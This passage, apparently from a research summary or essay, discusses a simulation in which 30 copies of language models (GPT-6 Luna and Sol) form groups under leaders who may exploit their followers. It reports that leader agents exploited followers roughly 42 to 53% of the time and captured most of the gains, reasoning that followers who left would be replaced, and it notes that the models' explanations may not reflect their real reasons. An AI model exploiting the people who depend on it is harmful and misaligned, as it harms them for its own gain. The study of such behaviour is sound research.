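| 8 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

A leader with a group of seven or fewer does better by being honest, while a leader with a larger group gains from exploitation. Dividing all 30 agents into groups of three to seven requires five to ten leaders. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this arrangement polycentric, meaning it has several centres of authority. Their result shows that the arrangement is possible, but not that agents will choose it.

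The researchers ran ten simulations with copies of GPT-6 Luna, a small language model from OpenAI. Five began with one leader in charge of everyone, and five began with 30 independent agents. Each simulation had 20 periods of five rounds, and exploited followers always had to leave at the end of a period.

Power repeatedly concentrated and then dispersed. At least two groups of three to seven agents existed in 117 of the 200 periods. Some groups grew to 14 agents, then lost members as their leaders exploited them, and new groups formed.

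The certainty of losing followers did little to restrain leaders. After the first period, leaders exploited followers 52.9% of the time in the simulations that began with a single leader, and 42.2% of the time in the other simulations. In the single-leader simulations, leaders also took 104.4% of the gains from sharing fees, so followers as a group did worse than if they had all stayed independent. In the other simulations, leaders took 91.9% of the gains.

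Leaders could gain from exploiting followers, even if those followers left, because they often found replacements. In a group of seven, a leader gains 1.96 from exploiting a follower. It loses 2.26 if that follower leaves and is never replaced, but only about 0.11 if a new one joins after five rounds. The right to leave therefore gives little protection to people who are easy to replace. This is a less extreme version of Kulveit and colleagues' worry about people whose labour nobody needs.

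The researchers also gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same decisions Luna had faced. Both models volunteered to lead in more than 96% of cases, but Sol chose to begin exploiting a follower in 41.8% of 1,988 decisions, compared with 31.8% for Luna. When only Sol chose exploitation, its written explanation was usually that lost followers would be replaced, while Luna's emphasised the higher fees. These explanations may not be the real reasons for the models' choices. Sol never played a whole game, so nobody knows how 30 copies of it would have behaved together.

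These simulations are weak evidence about how power works in firms. The researchers set the gain from exploitation and asked leaders directly whether to take it, whereas a real employer would normally instruct an agent not to cheat its staff. Followers could not see how a leader treated others, so leaders had no reputation to protect. There were also no courts, no auditors and no owner who could dismiss a leader. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that such safeguards could keep leaders of larger groups honest. Thirty copies of one model are also much more alike than thirty managers. Different instructions might have produced very different behaviour.

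The explanation for why leaving failed is more useful than the percentages, because researchers can look for the same mechanism among people. A delivery platform, for example, can replace couriers more easily in some cities than in others. If the mechanism matters in practice, researchers should find that the platform cuts pay and closes accounts more readily where couriers are easy to replace, even though it uses the same software everywhere.
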